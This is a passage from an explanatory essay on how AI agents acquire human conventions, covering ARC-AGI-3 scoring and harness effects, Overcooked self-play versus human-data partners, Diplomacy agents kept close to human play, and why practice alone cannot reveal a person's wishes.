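with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches the human on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third. The five levels have weights of 1 to 5, so its score for the game is

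$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = 10\%$$

although it completed two of the five levels. A very low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from complete failure.

Starting with random moves, as AlphaGo Zero did, would not work here. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed luck to help on the opening level. At that rate, an agent playing randomly would need about 10,000 attempts to earn its first reward. The testing software stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human player, so to do well, a model needs useful prior knowledge about what to try.

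The foundation states that humans can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two completed every level. This shows that each game can be solved without special training, but a typical person might not solve all of them.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the *Standard harness*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets the model keep notes of its own choosing as it plays. On another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. That software preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses it when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort:

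| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness, but even medium effort was almost enough with the Provider Adapter, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning, while no leading model on the leaderboard at the time had got past the first.

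Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software. That is partly fair, and 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with models tested on the same harness. But the Provider Adapter's description mentions only memory, not hints about the games. An agent that forgets its earlier reasoning can't make much use of practice, however well it reasons. DeepMind's expert-following agent likewise scored nothing without a memory.

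Other models have since caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The harness isn't listed, but the 99.95% given for GPT-6 is close to Astra's result on the Provider Adapter, so the new scores are probably not comparable with 62.7%.

### What the puzzles leave out

These results show that an AI doesn't always need a person to explain a new environment. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it did so by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. The equivalent for the racing program would be to work out how a heavier car handles from a few bends.

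The results are weaker evidence about contest training, because Astra is a language model that learned from human text before it learned from reward. It may also have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect this. The foundation's earlier puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't supplied the code. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of data from those puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 test games are private, so models can't memorise them, but developers could still generate thousands of similar games for practice.

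It is also unclear how much of the early difficulty came from finding the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of discovery in games, also reports results on text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. These versions kept roughly the same logic but are not part of the benchmark. The human advantage in number of steps did not reappear in them, so part of the original advantage may have come from people's ability to read a picture. The versions match the originals only approximately, though, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

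In one of the foundation's own tests, however, human help didn't carry over to every new game. Researchers wrote a harness containing strategies for a few public games, in effect a written lesson from people who had studied them, and then tried it on other games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, so it could read the grid well enough when it had a good strategy. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

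The benchmark leaves out most of what the driving instructor wants to teach. Its designers excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", so that the games would test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge. The games also wait for the player to act, and many let the player undo a move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize similarly cautions that closed puzzles, in which the same action always has the same effect, don't capture the open-ended real world. Players aren't told the goal, but they can see when they have completed a level, whereas a driver gets no such signal for being considerate at a junction.

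### Practising with the wrong partner

Conventions matter most when the program has to cooperate. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as possible. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version to test whether agents that practise only with copies of themselves can work with people.

Researchers recorded people playing a cooking game together and used behavioural cloning to make a simulated human partner. They then trained some agents by self-play and others with the simulated human. The self-play agents were excellent with their own copies but much worse with people. They relied on a partner taking the most efficient route and keeping to their routines, so they could block a person who did something else. The agents trained with the simulated human generally did better with real people, even though the simulated human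 did not play very well.

All the agents had the same correct reward, which was for delivering food. A small example shows why self-play didn't lead them to human habits. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and get 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If the other driver keeps right with probability $p$, the values of the two choices are

$$Q(\text{right}) = p, \qquad Q(\text{left}) = 1 - p$$

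In self-play, the other driver is a copy of the system. If the copies keep right 60% of the time early in training, keeping right scores 0.6 on average and keeping left scores 0.4, so training makes them keep right more often. Soon they always keep right and score 1. If nine out of ten human drivers keep left, the same policy averages 0.1 with people. More self-play can't correct this, because a copy that tried keeping left would crash into the others.

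In Go, a policy that achieves the guaranteed result does so against every opponent. The narrow road has two perfect solutions, but a driver following one does terribly with a driver following the other. A program can't tell from the road and the cars which solution people use, so it has to learn this from people or from records of what they do.

Later work showed that the system doesn't always need the information in advance. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained Overcooked agents without human data, using a varied group of self-play partners that included earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. These agents worked better with people than agents trained with a simulated human, apparently because they had learned to adapt to their partner. This worked because a cook in the game can watch for a few seconds, lose little by guessing wrong, and then adjust. But a driver who has to discover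 which side of the road people use may crash before being able to adjust.

None of these agents first learned to win and was then taught by a person. The human information came from the partner during reward training. But the racing program resembles the self-play cook, since it has trained only with drivers who behave as it does, and more races against copies would give it no practice with drivers who behave differently.

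### Staying close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and none can get far without help from others. They negotiate, write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, so any promise can be broken. With more than two players, the guarantee behind self-play in Go no longer applies. A strategy that works well among copies of itself may do badly with people, who form different alliances and punish different betrayals.

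Earlier research had found the same problem. An agent trained from scratch by self-play became very strong in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did well among agents like itself but poorly among agents that had learned from human games.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept their agents close to human play. They first trained a network to predict human moves, then used self-play to improve on it, with a penalty for departing from those predictions. This is the penalty described earlier for keeping a policy close to a teacher's, with the network trained on human games as the teacher. The penalty also applies to the simulated opponents. The agent estimates the value of each move from games among these players, so the estimates apply to games among people only if the players behave roughly as people do.

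The group published two such agents in 2022. Diplodocus, which played a version without messages, ranked first by rating in a tournament that included human experts. Cicero played the full game in an online league, where it negotiated with people in writing and scored well above their average. Its designers also had to train a language model on messages from human games, because self-play alone would not have taught it English.

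These agents needed both kinds of learning, because imitation alone would have reproduced ordinary human mistakes and self-play alone could have led to habits that other players didn't share. Their training began with human data, so they don't show that a finished self-play champion could be taught human conventions, but they do suggest a way to try. The racing program's owners could train a network on recordings of ordinary traffic, use it to control the other cars in the simulator, and penalise the program for driving very differently from the network.

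### What practice can find out

How much the instructor has to teach depends on what the program lacks. If it lacks an estimate of how long a loaded car takes to stop in the rain, it can measure that in practice, and its estimate will probably be better than hers. She may save it some time or prevent an accident while it learns, but she isn't needed for this when mistakes do little harm and the simulator is accurate.

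The program can't learn what other drivers do by practising in an empty town. Flashing headlights means "you go first" in some places and "I won't stop" in others. The program needs evidence from people to tell the difference, but nobody has to teach it deliberately. Recordings of ordinary traffic would be enough, as human games were for the Diplomacy agents. Careful practice among real drivers would also work if the program had learned to adapt to unfamiliar partners.

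Neither source settles how the instructor wants the program to drive. People speed, and a program that had learned to predict traffic perfectly would have learned that too. Let $R$ stand for her wishes and $D$ for everything the program experiences while practising. If nobody reacts to its driving, its experience is equally likely whatever she wants, so $P(D \mid R)$ is the same for every $R$ and

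$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)} = P(R)$$

A million more drives would leave the program as uncertain about her wishes as it was at the start. SIMA 2's practice avoided this problem because the scoring model had learned something about human wishes from human data. Silver and Sutton avoid it by letting users adjust the reward.

On a real road people do react to the program's driving, which provides some evidence, but their reactions need interpretation. A horn may mean that the program has cut in front of someone, or that it is waiting properly at a junction and the driver behind is in a hurry. If the program practised until nobody sounded a horn at it, it might learn to stop cutting in, but also to pull out too soon.
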